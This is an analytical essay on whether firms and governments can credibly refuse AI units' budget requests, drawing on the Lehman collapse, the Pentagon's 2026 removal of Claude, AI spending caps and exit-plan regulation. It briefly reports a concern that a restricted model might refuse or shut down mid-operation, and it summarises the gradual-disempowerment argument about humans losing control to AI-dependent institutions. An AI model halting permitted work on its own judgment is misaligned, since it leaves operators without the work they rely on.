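In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Investors could reasonably conclude that the government would also rescue a larger bank. Over the weekend of September 13, officials told bank executives that there would be no public money for Lehman Brothers. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company, and the government took a stake of almost 80 percent in the company.

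Lehman's everyday work turned out to be fairly replaceable. Barclays agreed within days to buy Lehman's North American brokerage, and the Federal Reserve lent the brokerage enough to stay open until the sale. Someone who considered only whether the work would continue immediately afterward might have thought that refusing to rescue Lehman was safe.

The damage spread through Lehman's debts. A large money market fund that customers treated as being as safe as a bank account held $785 million of them. On Tuesday the fund's shares fell below the one dollar that investors assumed they would always get back. Customers of other funds rushed to withdraw their money, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans had trouble paying their bills. By Friday the Treasury was guaranteeing money market funds. Within three weeks Congress had approved $700 billion for the financial system.

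AIG was harder to refuse on both counts. It had sold banks a form of insurance against losses on mortgage investments, and nobody could take over those promises overnight. If AIG had failed, the banks it protected would have had to absorb the losses the same week other lenders were cutting them off.

Economists disagree about whether the government chose to let Lehman Brothers fail or had no legal way to save it. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, maintained that the law allowed a loan only against adequate collateral, and that Lehman didn't have it. Laurence Ball (2018), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, examined the firm's accounts and argued that it had enough collateral, and that officials let it fail under political pressure and badly underestimated the consequences. If Bernanke is right, the case is an example of a rule preventing an approver from lending, rather than of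 an approver choosing to refuse. The officials' quick reversal over AIG fits Ball's account a little better, but it doesn't settle the matter, since they could honestly have judged AIG's insurance businesses to be better collateral.

On either account, the refusal won very little. Lehman's shareholders lost nearly everything, which should have taught other firms to be careful. But those firms also watched the government rescue AIG the next day and then much of the banking system, so the lesson they took may well have been to avoid being first. (Regulators later required large banks to write plans for their own failure.)

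The order of events also mattered. Lehman's failure used up the financial system's spare capacity, and by Tuesday, lenders who might have helped AIG were hoarding cash in case they were next. Similarly, refusing one of the parcel carrier's five AI units made it more expensive to refuse a second.

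## Attempts to withdraw or ration AI, and how replaceable it proved

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense decided to remove Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic and the only large language model on its classified networks. American forces were using Claude in the war on Iran while officials worked out how to replace it, and the removal took about seven months. Contractors and staff had predicted trouble, so their predictions can be compared with what happened.

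### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic passed the Pentagon's security reviews for classified work in late 2024, before any other AI company, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude's main task was sifting intelligence reports and summarizing what they had in common, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and Pentagon programmers used it to write code.

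Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude was not connected to any weapon. People still did each job with its help, so it was not quite an AI unit, though many of them had rebuilt their work around it.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon objected to a vendor trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. The government typically reserves that label for adversaries (Tiron, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

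The original deadline, six months from Hegseth's announcement, would have been August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. On April 2 she sent a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved it to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that the Air Force did not issue its own version, less than a page long, until May 21, and that its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9. Some contractors may have had trouble answering, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer can't always tell which ones contain Claude.

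Davies also allowed exceptions for activities that were critical to a mission and had "no viable alternative" to Claude (Alper 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected many exemption requests. Davies told officials to start the ramp-down with the systems that supported the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. She gave security as her reason, but this order also leaves the most time for the replacements that would do the most harm if they failed.

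### Users who expected a reversal

Many users didn't want to give Claude up. In a March story in Air Force Times, one contractor said career IT staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

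Others delayed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. In Kornai's account, a firm spends freely because it expects the state to give in. Here the users expected their own leaders to give in, and put off the work that would have made that unnecessary.

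Suppose an agency can replace Claude now for $1 million. If it waits, it will spend $4 million on a rushed replacement if the ban holds and nothing if the ban ends. Waiting makes sense if the agency thinks a reversal is more than 75 percent likely. But the agencies' choices also affect that likelihood, and if enough of them waited because they expected a reversal, they could have caused one. The Pentagon would have reached its deadline with a great deal of work that still needed Claude, which would have given it a much stronger reason to extend the deadline or settle.

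Contractors who hoped to wait out the restrictions had some grounds for doing so. The deadline had slipped by 33 days. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 2 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the administration trusted Anthropic. But the next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, posted that the company was still a designated risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

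A US appeals court upheld the remaining designation of Anthropic on September 25, by which time most of the work had moved. Two of the three judges found the Pentagon's action reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### How the removal ended

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. The replacements he named were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and others with downloadable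 weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, and Sankar sells a platform whose commercial growth he attributes to customers' ability to switch models. Neither said how many hours or how much money the move took. "No operational impact" is also a narrow claim, because a military can keep every operation running while its analysts work evenings in Excel. Some analysts evidently lost time in March.

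Even so, the removal went faster than the warnings suggested. If Michael's figure is roughly right, the Pentagon moved nine-tenths of the work in six and a half months, while Saunders had expected certification alone to take at least a year. Saunders was estimating the time to replace one system with another, but much of the work probably needed only a new model inside a system the Pentagon had already approved. A source close to Palantir had told Scientific American in March that swapping the models was simple. People who use a system every day know best how hard it would be to replace, but they also tend to like it, so an approver should probably discount their estimates somewhat.

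It mattered most that rivals were available. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. By the time Michael spoke at a security conference in the spring, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, which MeriTalk names as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael later said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. In February the Pentagon had no approved fallback on its classified networks, but several companies could supply one within months and wanted the business.

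The phase-out also made the refusal much cheaper. Claude kept working while its replacements were tested, and Anthropic had said it would help with a smooth transition. A similar phase-out would help the parcel carrier described earlier, because most of its $27 million cost of refusing is work left undone during the 30-day replacement. If the old unit keeps running until then, the carrier loses only the $3 million switching cost, and its approver can comfortably refuse a $10 million request. But this requires a unit that can carry on without the extra money and a team that keeps doing its work properly until it is replaced. The trucking company's finance director can't do the same on the 21st, because his unit has already run out of compute.

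### How it differed from a budget request

More money wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth argued that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation, and the appeals court's majority took that danger seriously. An approver who believes this sees a risk in keeping the supplier at any price. The trucking company's director has no such objection to his scheduling unit, so if it asks for $40,000, he can end the problem by paying. The Pentagon case therefore shows that an approver can carry out an expensive refusal when he badly wants to, but it is weak evidence that he would refuse to cover an ordinary overrun.

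Anthropic was also an outside company with other customers. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet the company kept its position on surveillance and weapons. A team inside a company depends on one approver for everything and would probably have given way sooner. But the Pentagon could drop Anthropic without laying off any of its own people, while a director who shuts down an internal unit has to face the staff who built it.

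The ban was weakest where Anthropic had no close rival. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which the Pentagon oversees, was using Mythos Preview. This newer Anthropic model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and only about 40 organizations had access to it. By June, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping NSA staff build their own applications with it (Curry, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, 2026). Michael said that Anthropic would not be a vendor to the department but that models like Mythos were "sort of a different category".

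The Pentagon removed Claude from work that several companies' models could do, while one of its own agencies took up an Anthropic model that no other company could match. We would expect this if AI is harder to refuse when it is harder to replace. Later in June, however, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed restrictions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Michael also expected rivals to catch up soon, which would remove the main reason for making an exception.

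### Caps on what employees can spend

Some companies have tried to refuse only additional spending on AI. Uber, the ride-hailing company, used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped how much each employee could spend. In June, the bank Citi switched off some of its more expensive models. Employees at both companies kept most of their access to AI but lost the most expensive part.

These refusals were credible because no operation stopped when they took effect. An engineer who reaches a monthly cap on the 21st can write the remaining code by hand, use a cheaper model, or leave a task for next month. The trucking company's AI unit has no human user who can do that. Uber and Citi limited employees' use of AI rather than AI units' own requests, so their caps don't show whether either company could refuse a unit that ran something its customers needed every day.

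A company can cap each person's AI use and still have a soft budget overall. Suppose it spends its whole annual budget by the end of April, then introduces a cap that halves monthly spending. The remaining eight months cost as much as the first four, so the company spends twice its budget for the year. To stay within budget, it would have had to stop all spending on AI in May. By introducing the cap instead, the approver refuses further growth in spending but accepts an overrun as large as the original budget.

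The best argument against caps is that they may save money on AI by wasting employees' time, which is more expensive. If an engineer costs her employer $20,000 a month and uses $2,000 of AI, a $1,000 cap saves the cost of 5 percent of her time, or about one working day. If the extra AI was saving her three days a month, the cap loses money. Caps also affect the heaviest users most, and those users may be wasting tokens or may have learned to use AI well. Some of them will switch to personal accounts, which takes the spending off the company's books and puts company data outside its control.

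But the engineer may not know how much time AI saves her. In early 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then and may no longer slow programmers down. The gap between how much time the programmers thought they had saved and how long they took is still a good reason for an approver to want evidence besides the engineer's own estimate before lifting a cap.

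A company can get that evidence by capping some teams and not others. If the capped teams deliver as much as before, the AI use above the cap was worth little. If they fall behind, the company loses a few weeks of output, and the approver can raise the cap the same day.

### Whether people can take the work back

Uber's engineers could write code by hand because they had done it for years, but that fallback may not last. When METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools, it had trouble finding people who would work without them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, since people would hold back the tasks where it helped most.

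These developers could presumably still have done the tasks without AI, though slowly and reluctantly. But an approver needs fallback staff who are willing as well as able to do the work, and staff who can find another job don't have to put up with months of work they dislike. The trucking company's two planners, for example, might cover a fifth of the routes for ten days and then resign.

People who work with AI may also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers in Poland that began using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without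 it in the three months after.

This was not a randomized trial, and the doctors' workload is another possible explanation. The centers did 795 of the examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain why, even with the AI's help, the doctors found growths in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found alone a few months earlier.

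If skills do fade at something like this rate, the effect on the cost of refusing a unit depends on how large the fallback was. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the trucking company's planners lost a fifth of their ability, they would cover 16 percent of the routes instead of 20, and each day without the unit would cost $100,800 instead of $96,000. The director would hardly notice, because his fallback was already small. The parcel carrier's fallback is larger. If it fell from 60 percent of the work to 48 percent, the cost of refusing the unit would rise from $27 million to $34.2 million, and the carrier's accounts would not show the increase.

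A few sudden withdrawals have let researchers measure more directly how replaceable AI is. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Part of the recovery may have come from evasion, because Italians' use of tools to bypass the block also rose.

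In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early estimate of a 50 percent drop therefore looks too simple. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time of the ban, so Italian programmers had had little time to lose their old working habits. A similar block today would interrupt people who have used AI for years, as well as agents that do whole jobs on their own.

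### Replacing the model and replacing the unit

An AI unit is in some ways easier to replace than a human department. A company can put another model into the same software, sometimes within minutes. Once its engineers have one working copy of the replacement, they can start forty more the same afternoon, whereas twelve new planners would each need training. The company can also give the old and new units the same orders for a week and compare their schedules, while sending only the old unit's schedule to the drivers. Few companies could afford to run two human departments side by side.

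Falling prices also help. Suppose the carrier pays $1 million a month to run its unit and a rival model would do the same work for half that. The saving would repay the $3 million switching cost in six months, so the approver has a reason to switch even if the unit never asks for more. A team that knows this will be careful about what it requests.

The model is only one part of the unit, though. According to Air Force Times, Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild some of them. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The trucking company's unit has two years of notes on building sites. Another model could read them but might interpret their private shorthand differently, and nobody would notice the mistake until a forty-ton truck got stuck in a lane.

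Users also have to learn how the new model fails. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Some of the difficulty of switching therefore comes later, when the new model seems to be working, and an approver who asks only how many days work will stop would miss it.

The platform a model runs on can matter more than which model it is. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of using it there was worth four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, rather than the replacement models. A company that moves its AI unit to an equally good model but loses such connections could see a similar drop in productivity.

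Speed is probably the most serious obstacle to using people as a fallback. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If an armed force came to rely on a new plan of that size every working day, doing the work by hand would require ten teams of 50 planners, each starting on a different day, and every plan would still be two weeks old when it was ready. Sankar has an interest in giving impressive figures, but the problem would remain even if he exaggerated tenfold. An organization that has used AI to do more work, and not just to do the same work with fewer people, never had enough staff to do the added work by hand.

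For such work the only realistic fallback is another AI. This probably makes it easier to refuse a particular AI unit than a particular human department, provided that a second system has the necessary approvals, data and connections before the approver needs it. Most of the delay in replacing Claude came from approvals, paperwork and rebuilding, which an organization can complete in advance. Without that preparation, even an excellent rival model is of little use when the current one stops.

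### Dependence on one AI and on AI in general

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) forecast a much broader dependence on AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and cooperate. As AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions will need people less, and people will lose influence over them. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Each replacement of human work may look sensible to the organization that makes it, and an organization that keeps using people may lose to competitors.

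The Pentagon succeeded in removing Claude, but it replaced it with AI from several other companies, and staff who went back to Excel seem to have done so only as a stopgap. The removal is therefore weak evidence against this forecast. An approver there can now refuse any one supplier more easily than in January 2026, but refusing all of them at once has probably become harder because more of the department's work runs on AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

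The spending caps fit the same pattern. Uber and Citi decided how much AI to buy and which models to use, but they kept using AI. These cases suggest that competition between AI suppliers, which made the Pentagon's refusal possible, does little to slow dependence on AI as a whole. They cover a single year, so they can't show where the trend leads, and they don't test the larger claim that people will lose influence over their governments.

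Kulveit and colleagues' argument also allows for organizations to resist. An approver can keep human planners, limit what a unit does, or turn down the next increment, as Uber did. Competitive pressure works against these measures because each costs money now, while its benefit is hard to see until the approver needs to refuse.

### A team that was easy to refuse

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the opposite problem from the scheduling unit. In July 2023 the company announced that the team would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned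 that month and wrote that it had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

This was a team of human researchers, and it was asking only for what the company had publicly promised. The promise covered a fixed amount of compute, so it also became easier to keep over time. If OpenAI's total supply had doubled, the team's share would have fallen to 10 percent. The company had not said how it would spread the compute over the four years, so it could have planned to provide most of it later, but it closed the team in less than a year.

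Refusing the team chips did OpenAI very little immediate harm. If the team's experiments waited another month, ChatGPT kept running and customers kept paying. Any harm from neglecting the research would come years later, and much of it would fall on people outside the company. Denying chips to the products that competed for them could cause losses within hours.

Company politics may also have played a part. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had joined the board's attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. A team with better relations with Altman might have received more compute. But it would still have had to ask for it as a favor, because refusing the request would not have stopped any part of OpenAI's daily business.

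## Ways to keep a refusal believable, and what they cost

OpenAI could refuse its Superalignment team because little of its daily business depended on that team. Approvers who want to be able to refuse a more important unit have to prepare before the request arrives. They can limit the money they have access to, change what they gain by refusing, reduce the damage a refusal does, or make sure spending stops when they say so. All of these have drawbacks, and some work only for units that were already fairly easy to refuse.

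### Splitting the money between two funders

Dewatripont and Maskin's model explains why a single bank pays twice for a poor project. They also showed why the project might not get a second round of funding when there are two banks. Maskin and Xu describe a simple version in which each bank can afford only one round, so an entrepreneur who needs a second has to go to a bank that didn't supervise the first.

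Suppose the trucking company's finance director can pay the first $10 million for the purchasing system, but the second $10 million would have to come from the parent company. The parent can't see how closely he supervised the work, so it can't tie its terms to his supervision and asks for a fixed share of the finished system's value. To get $10 million back from a $15 million system, it needs two-thirds, which leaves the director a third of any value his supervision adds. If a month of close supervision costs him $1 million and adds $2 million to the system's value, he would do it if he kept the whole gain. But his third is only about $670,000, so he skips it.

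If weaker supervision cuts the system's expected value from $15 million to $11 million, paying another $10 million nets only $1 million. Stopping still yields $2 million in salvage, so the director refuses to pay, despite being no stricter than before. The team's members lose $1 million if the project stops halfway, and they can predict that it will, so they don't propose the project.

But weaker supervision also hurts good projects that are slow. A system worth $23 million would earn the company $3 million after two payments of $10 million. If split funding also lowers that system's value by $4 million, the company would lose $1 million and shouldn't start it. The company would give up every slow project worth between $20 million and $24 million.

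Maskin and Xu also describe a model by Huang and Xu in which two funders deliberately learn different things about a project. If the project needs more money, the best way to continue depends on what both funders know, but each has a private reason to misreport what it knows. Since they can't agree on a sensible plan, they may do better to liquidate the project. The model predicts that risky research should have several independent investors, as venture capital usually does, while a single funder can handle safer work.

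Independence is hard to arrange inside a company because two departments that each hold half the money still report to the same chief executive, who can order them to share information and pool their budgets. Split funding also does little about the damage that stopping a project causes outside it. If the warehouses already rely on the half-built system and stopping would cost them $4 million, the company loses $2 million by stopping and gains $1 million by finishing, even with the weaker supervision. For the scheduling unit, where refusing costs $960,000 and paying costs $40,000, a second funder would have to be very badly informed to refuse.

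A single approver can get a similar result from a fixed budget and a queue of good projects. Suppose the director has $10 million left for the year, and another team has a project that would earn $4 million on that money. Finishing the purchasing system gains him $5 million. Stopping it gains him $2 million in salvage and $4 million from the other project, so he refuses. According to Maskin and Xu, Berglöf and Roland use this reasoning to explain why banks with plenty of promising borrowers are tougher on bad ones. The method stops working if the director can ask the board for another $10 million, because then he would fund both projects.

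An approver who can't stop projects later could also screen them harder at the start. Qian and Xu argue that the Soviet Union relied on such screening because it couldn't credibly cut off a bad project. Screening worked fairly well in aerospace, where engineers already understood the physics, and badly in computing, where the science was new. A company proposing AI projects of a kind nobody has built before is probably closer to the Soviet computer industry.

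### Appointing someone stricter

The company could instead leave the money in one place and change who decides. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed this for central banks. Once businesses and workers have agreed on prices and wages, a government is tempted to create unexpected inflation, which raises employment for a while. People foresee this, so they expect high inflation from the start. Rogoff showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

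A company's equivalent would be a budget controller who dislikes overspending more than the shareholders do. Suppose the controller counts each extra dollar spent as $1.40. The second payment for the purchasing system, $10 million, then counts as $14 million, so finishing a system worth $15 million seems to gain only $1 million. The controller takes the $2 million in salvage instead, and units stop submitting poor projects. Any controller who counted a dollar as more than $1.30 would do the same.

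This controller would treat the scheduling unit's $40,000 request as if it cost $56,000, and would still approve it to avoid losing $960,000. To refuse, the controller would have to count each dollar spent as more than $24, and someone that strict would also let the parcel carrier's deliveries pile up for a month rather than spend $2 million. Rogoff similarly found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because a stricter one responds badly to large shocks. A sensibly strict controller therefore deters poor projects but barely hardens the budget constraint on an indispensable unit.

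The chief executive can also overrule the controller. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that contracts between a government and its central bank merely relocate the commitment problem, since the government must resist the temptation to change the contract. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, reply that delegation does help if replacing the central banker is costly. In the purchasing example, the company gains $3 million by overruling the controller and finishing the system. If the controller's resignation, the search for a replacement and the loss of authority would cost more than that, the refusal stands. Overruling a refusal of the scheduling unit would save $920,000, so overruling the controller must cost the company at least that much for the refusal to be believable, even though the request is for only $40,000.

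Delay can protect a delegate too. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, thinks an independent central bank is useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, provided that doing so takes time. But he points out that the delay comes from people who want to stall, and in a unanimous legislature nobody does. The same problem arises at the company, where everyone wants the trucks moving again the morning after they stop, so nobody would stall to protect the refusal.

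Choosing the right person is difficult because a candidate can pretend to be strict. Rogoff suggests looking at the candidate's career, friends and past statements. He also favors long terms in office, since someone who will still be there for the next ten requests has more reason to care what requesters learn from this one. An annual bonus gives the approver less reason to care. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Faure-Grimaud and Rochet in which new bank managers may be tougher than the old ones because they know less about the existing loans and so can get less out of a rescue. A newcomer at the trucking company would have the same advantage but find it harder to tell a real shortage from an exaggerated one.

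A written rule avoids the problem of choosing a person, but its drafters can't foresee every shock, and Rogoff warns that a vague exemption invites abuse. An exemption can also let most cases through. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, a certificate saved about seven in eight weapons programs.

### Refusing one unit to influence thirty others

A refusal that loses money on its own may still pay off if other teams are watching. When the parcel carrier's unit asks for $10 million and replacing it takes 30 days, refusal costs $27 million and saves $10 million, a net loss of $17 million. Suppose the carrier has 30 other AI units, and each would cut wasteful spending by $1 million a quarter if its team stopped expecting a rescue. The carrier would save $30 million a quarter and recover its loss in about seven weeks. If only five teams changed their behavior, recovery would take about ten months, and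 if none did, the carrier would not recover the loss.

What other teams learn from a refusal depends on how they interpret it. They may decide that the approver disliked the team he refused, or that after such a bad month he can't afford to refuse anyone else. A team whose unit would cost $60 million to lose learns little when he accepts a loss of $27 million. Teams also learn little when he refuses an easily replaced unit, because any approver would have done that.

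This may explain why fewer approvers than one might expect have tough reputations, even when they deal with the same teams for years. Refusals that don't hurt the approver convince nobody, and the first convincing one hurts a lot for an uncertain benefit. Rogoff adds that reputation is fragile even in theory, because many of the models allow an outcome in which people never believe the central bank. He thinks simple rules help, since the public has to be able to see when the bank has broken one. By the same reasoning, "no team gets more than its quarterly allotment" is a better rule than "no unjustified overruns", because any team can check whether the approver kept to it.

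The approver also has a reputation to lose with other people. Sargent (2018), in lecture slides comparing the early United States with the European Union, distinguishes a government's reputation with its creditors from its reputation with its states. When Congress refused to rescue the states in the 1840s, it damaged its reputation with creditors and improved its reputation with the states. According to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, the refusal made later crises and requests for rescue less likely. A carrier that refuses its sorting unit may impress 30 teams but lose customers who know only that their parcels are late.

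Announcing a strict rule before earning a reputation for enforcement can increase overspending. Dovis and Kirpalani (2017), in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*, model local governments that don't know whether the central government would let them fail. Fiscal rules reduce local borrowing if the central government already has a good reputation, but increase it if its reputation is poor. One plausible reason is that a rule reveals sooner whether limits will be enforced. Suppose teams think there is a 40 percent chance that their director means what he says, which restrains their spending a little. If he announces that any overrun in March will bring a cut in April, and then doesn't make the cut, by May the teams will know he didn't mean it and will lose that reason for restraint.

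Dovis and Kirpalani also find that governments with poor reputations may adopt binding rules anyway, as a signal. A strict spending policy is therefore weak evidence that anybody will enforce it.

### Making a refusal less damaging

Even when an approver is strict or has a reputation for refusing, a refusal still leaves the trucks in the yard. The most direct way to make a refusal credible is to reduce the damage it does. A fallback can do this, but some kinds are poor value.

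The trucking company could rehire planners. Refusing a $40,000 request for ten days makes sense only if the refusal costs less than $4,000 a day, or 3⅓ percent of the $120,000 at stake. To keep losses that low, the company would need ten planners, eight more than it has, because each can cover about a tenth of the routes. If each cost $7,000 a month, the director would pay $56,000 a month to be able to refuse a $40,000 request. He might still want some of them in case the unit breaks down, but he shouldn't hire them just to be able to refuse requests.

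A cheaper solution is to build the unit so that it can run on less money. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that an agent nearing the end of its budget should degrade gradually, by simplifying its approach, accepting lower quality or negotiating for more resources. Negotiating would bring back the request the director wants to avoid, but the first two options could help him. Suppose the unit has a basic mode that tests one version of each route, costs $1,000 a day and produces schedules that lose 2 percent of the daily value. If the director sets aside $10,000 that the unit can spend only on this mode, a refusal on the 21st costs him that $10,000 plus $24,000 in worse schedules. The total is less than $40,000, so he can refuse. If the basic schedules lost 5 percent, he would do better to pay.

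The director has to control the reserve himself. If the unit can spend it on testing more routes in the first week, it will be gone by the 21st like everything else.

#### A second supplier

For the parcel carrier, by far the largest cost of refusing comes from the 30 days it takes to replace the unit. Suppose the carrier keeps a rival system connected and tested for $200,000 a month, which cuts the replacement time to five days and the cost of refusal from $27 million to $7 million. If the unit asks for $10 million, the carrier can switch and save $3 million, slightly more than the $2.4 million that a year of standby costs. The carrier still can't credibly refuse a one-time request for $6 million, so the standby limits how much the unit can get but doesn't make the unit's budget constraint hard.

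Many companies already use several suppliers of some kind. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 107 enterprises. Of these, 85 percent use two or more orchestration tools, the software that coordinates AI agents, and more than two-thirds plan to change platforms within a year. This suggests that they don't consider themselves trapped, but tools that do different jobs can't replace one another, and several tools may call the same model. The Pentagon depended on a single model, and it took months before rival models could take over.

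#### Switching the unit off for practice

An approver can test a fallback by using it before he has to. Netflix did something similar around 2010, when it began running Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut off Netflix's servers during working hours, when engineers were there to deal with the damage. The engineers learned to build services that could survive the loss of a server.

Suppose the carrier's engineers say the rival system could take over in five days, but the approver thinks 15 days is equally likely. Refusal would cost $7 million in the first case and $15 million in the second, or $11 million on average, so he pays the $10 million request. If he knew the takeover would last five days, he would refuse and save $3 million. Since that case has a 50 percent chance, finding out is worth $1.5 million on average. He could find out by switching off the unit in one region, where its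 work is worth $400,000 a day. With 40 percent of that work uncovered, a five-day trial would cost at most $800,000.

The trial also keeps depot staff in practice, which should slow the loss of skill. But a trial in a quiet week makes the fallback look better than it is, and a team that knows the date can prepare in ways it couldn't for an emergency. Success in one region doesn't show that the rival system could take over all five regions at once. For work such as checking hospital prescriptions, the old unit should keep running in the background during the trial so that staff can compare its answers with the fallback's.

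### Exit plans, and what happened when banks failed

European law requires banks to prepare for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, covers suppliers of digital services, including AI. Before signing a contract for an important function, a bank must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the bank already relies too heavily on it. The bank must identify alternatives and write a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also test the plan well enough and review it from time to time.

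The contract must oblige the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period. This could matter more than the rest, since a phase-out would leave the parcel carrier with only the switching cost. However, the act doesn't require a bank to practice by actually switching. A team within the bank also isn't an outside supplier, even if the company that provides its model is.

It is too early to know how well these exit plans work. Plans for the failure of banks themselves are older. Regulators began to require them after the 2008 crisis, and authorities have since had several chances to use them.

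The most successful case was Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank that ran out of cash in June 2017. The European Union's resolution authority wiped out its shareholders and junior creditors and sold it overnight to Santander, a bigger Spanish bank, for one euro. Branches opened the next morning, and taxpayers paid nothing. But the authority didn't follow the bank's plan, which had relied on converting debt into shares. It could refuse a rescue because another bank could take over the work immediately.

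Credit Suisse also had a resolution plan when customers were withdrawing their money in March 2023. The Swiss authorities judged it too risky to carry out during a banking panic, so they arranged a takeover by UBS, with large loans from the central bank and a government guarantee against up to 9 billion francs of losses. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates regulators, later concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan. If so, the plan was feasible but didn't make refusal attractive enough for them to choose it. Silicon Valley Bank in California, which collapsed that March, had filed its first plan only three months earlier. Within two days of the collapse, the US government promised to protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the usual insurance limit.

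The outcomes at Banco Popular and Credit Suisse depended more on finding a buyer than on a document. UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse also left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two, so the Swiss authorities will have a weaker fallback if UBS gets into trouble. A company that replaces a failing AI unit with its only standby has the same problem until it finds another standby.

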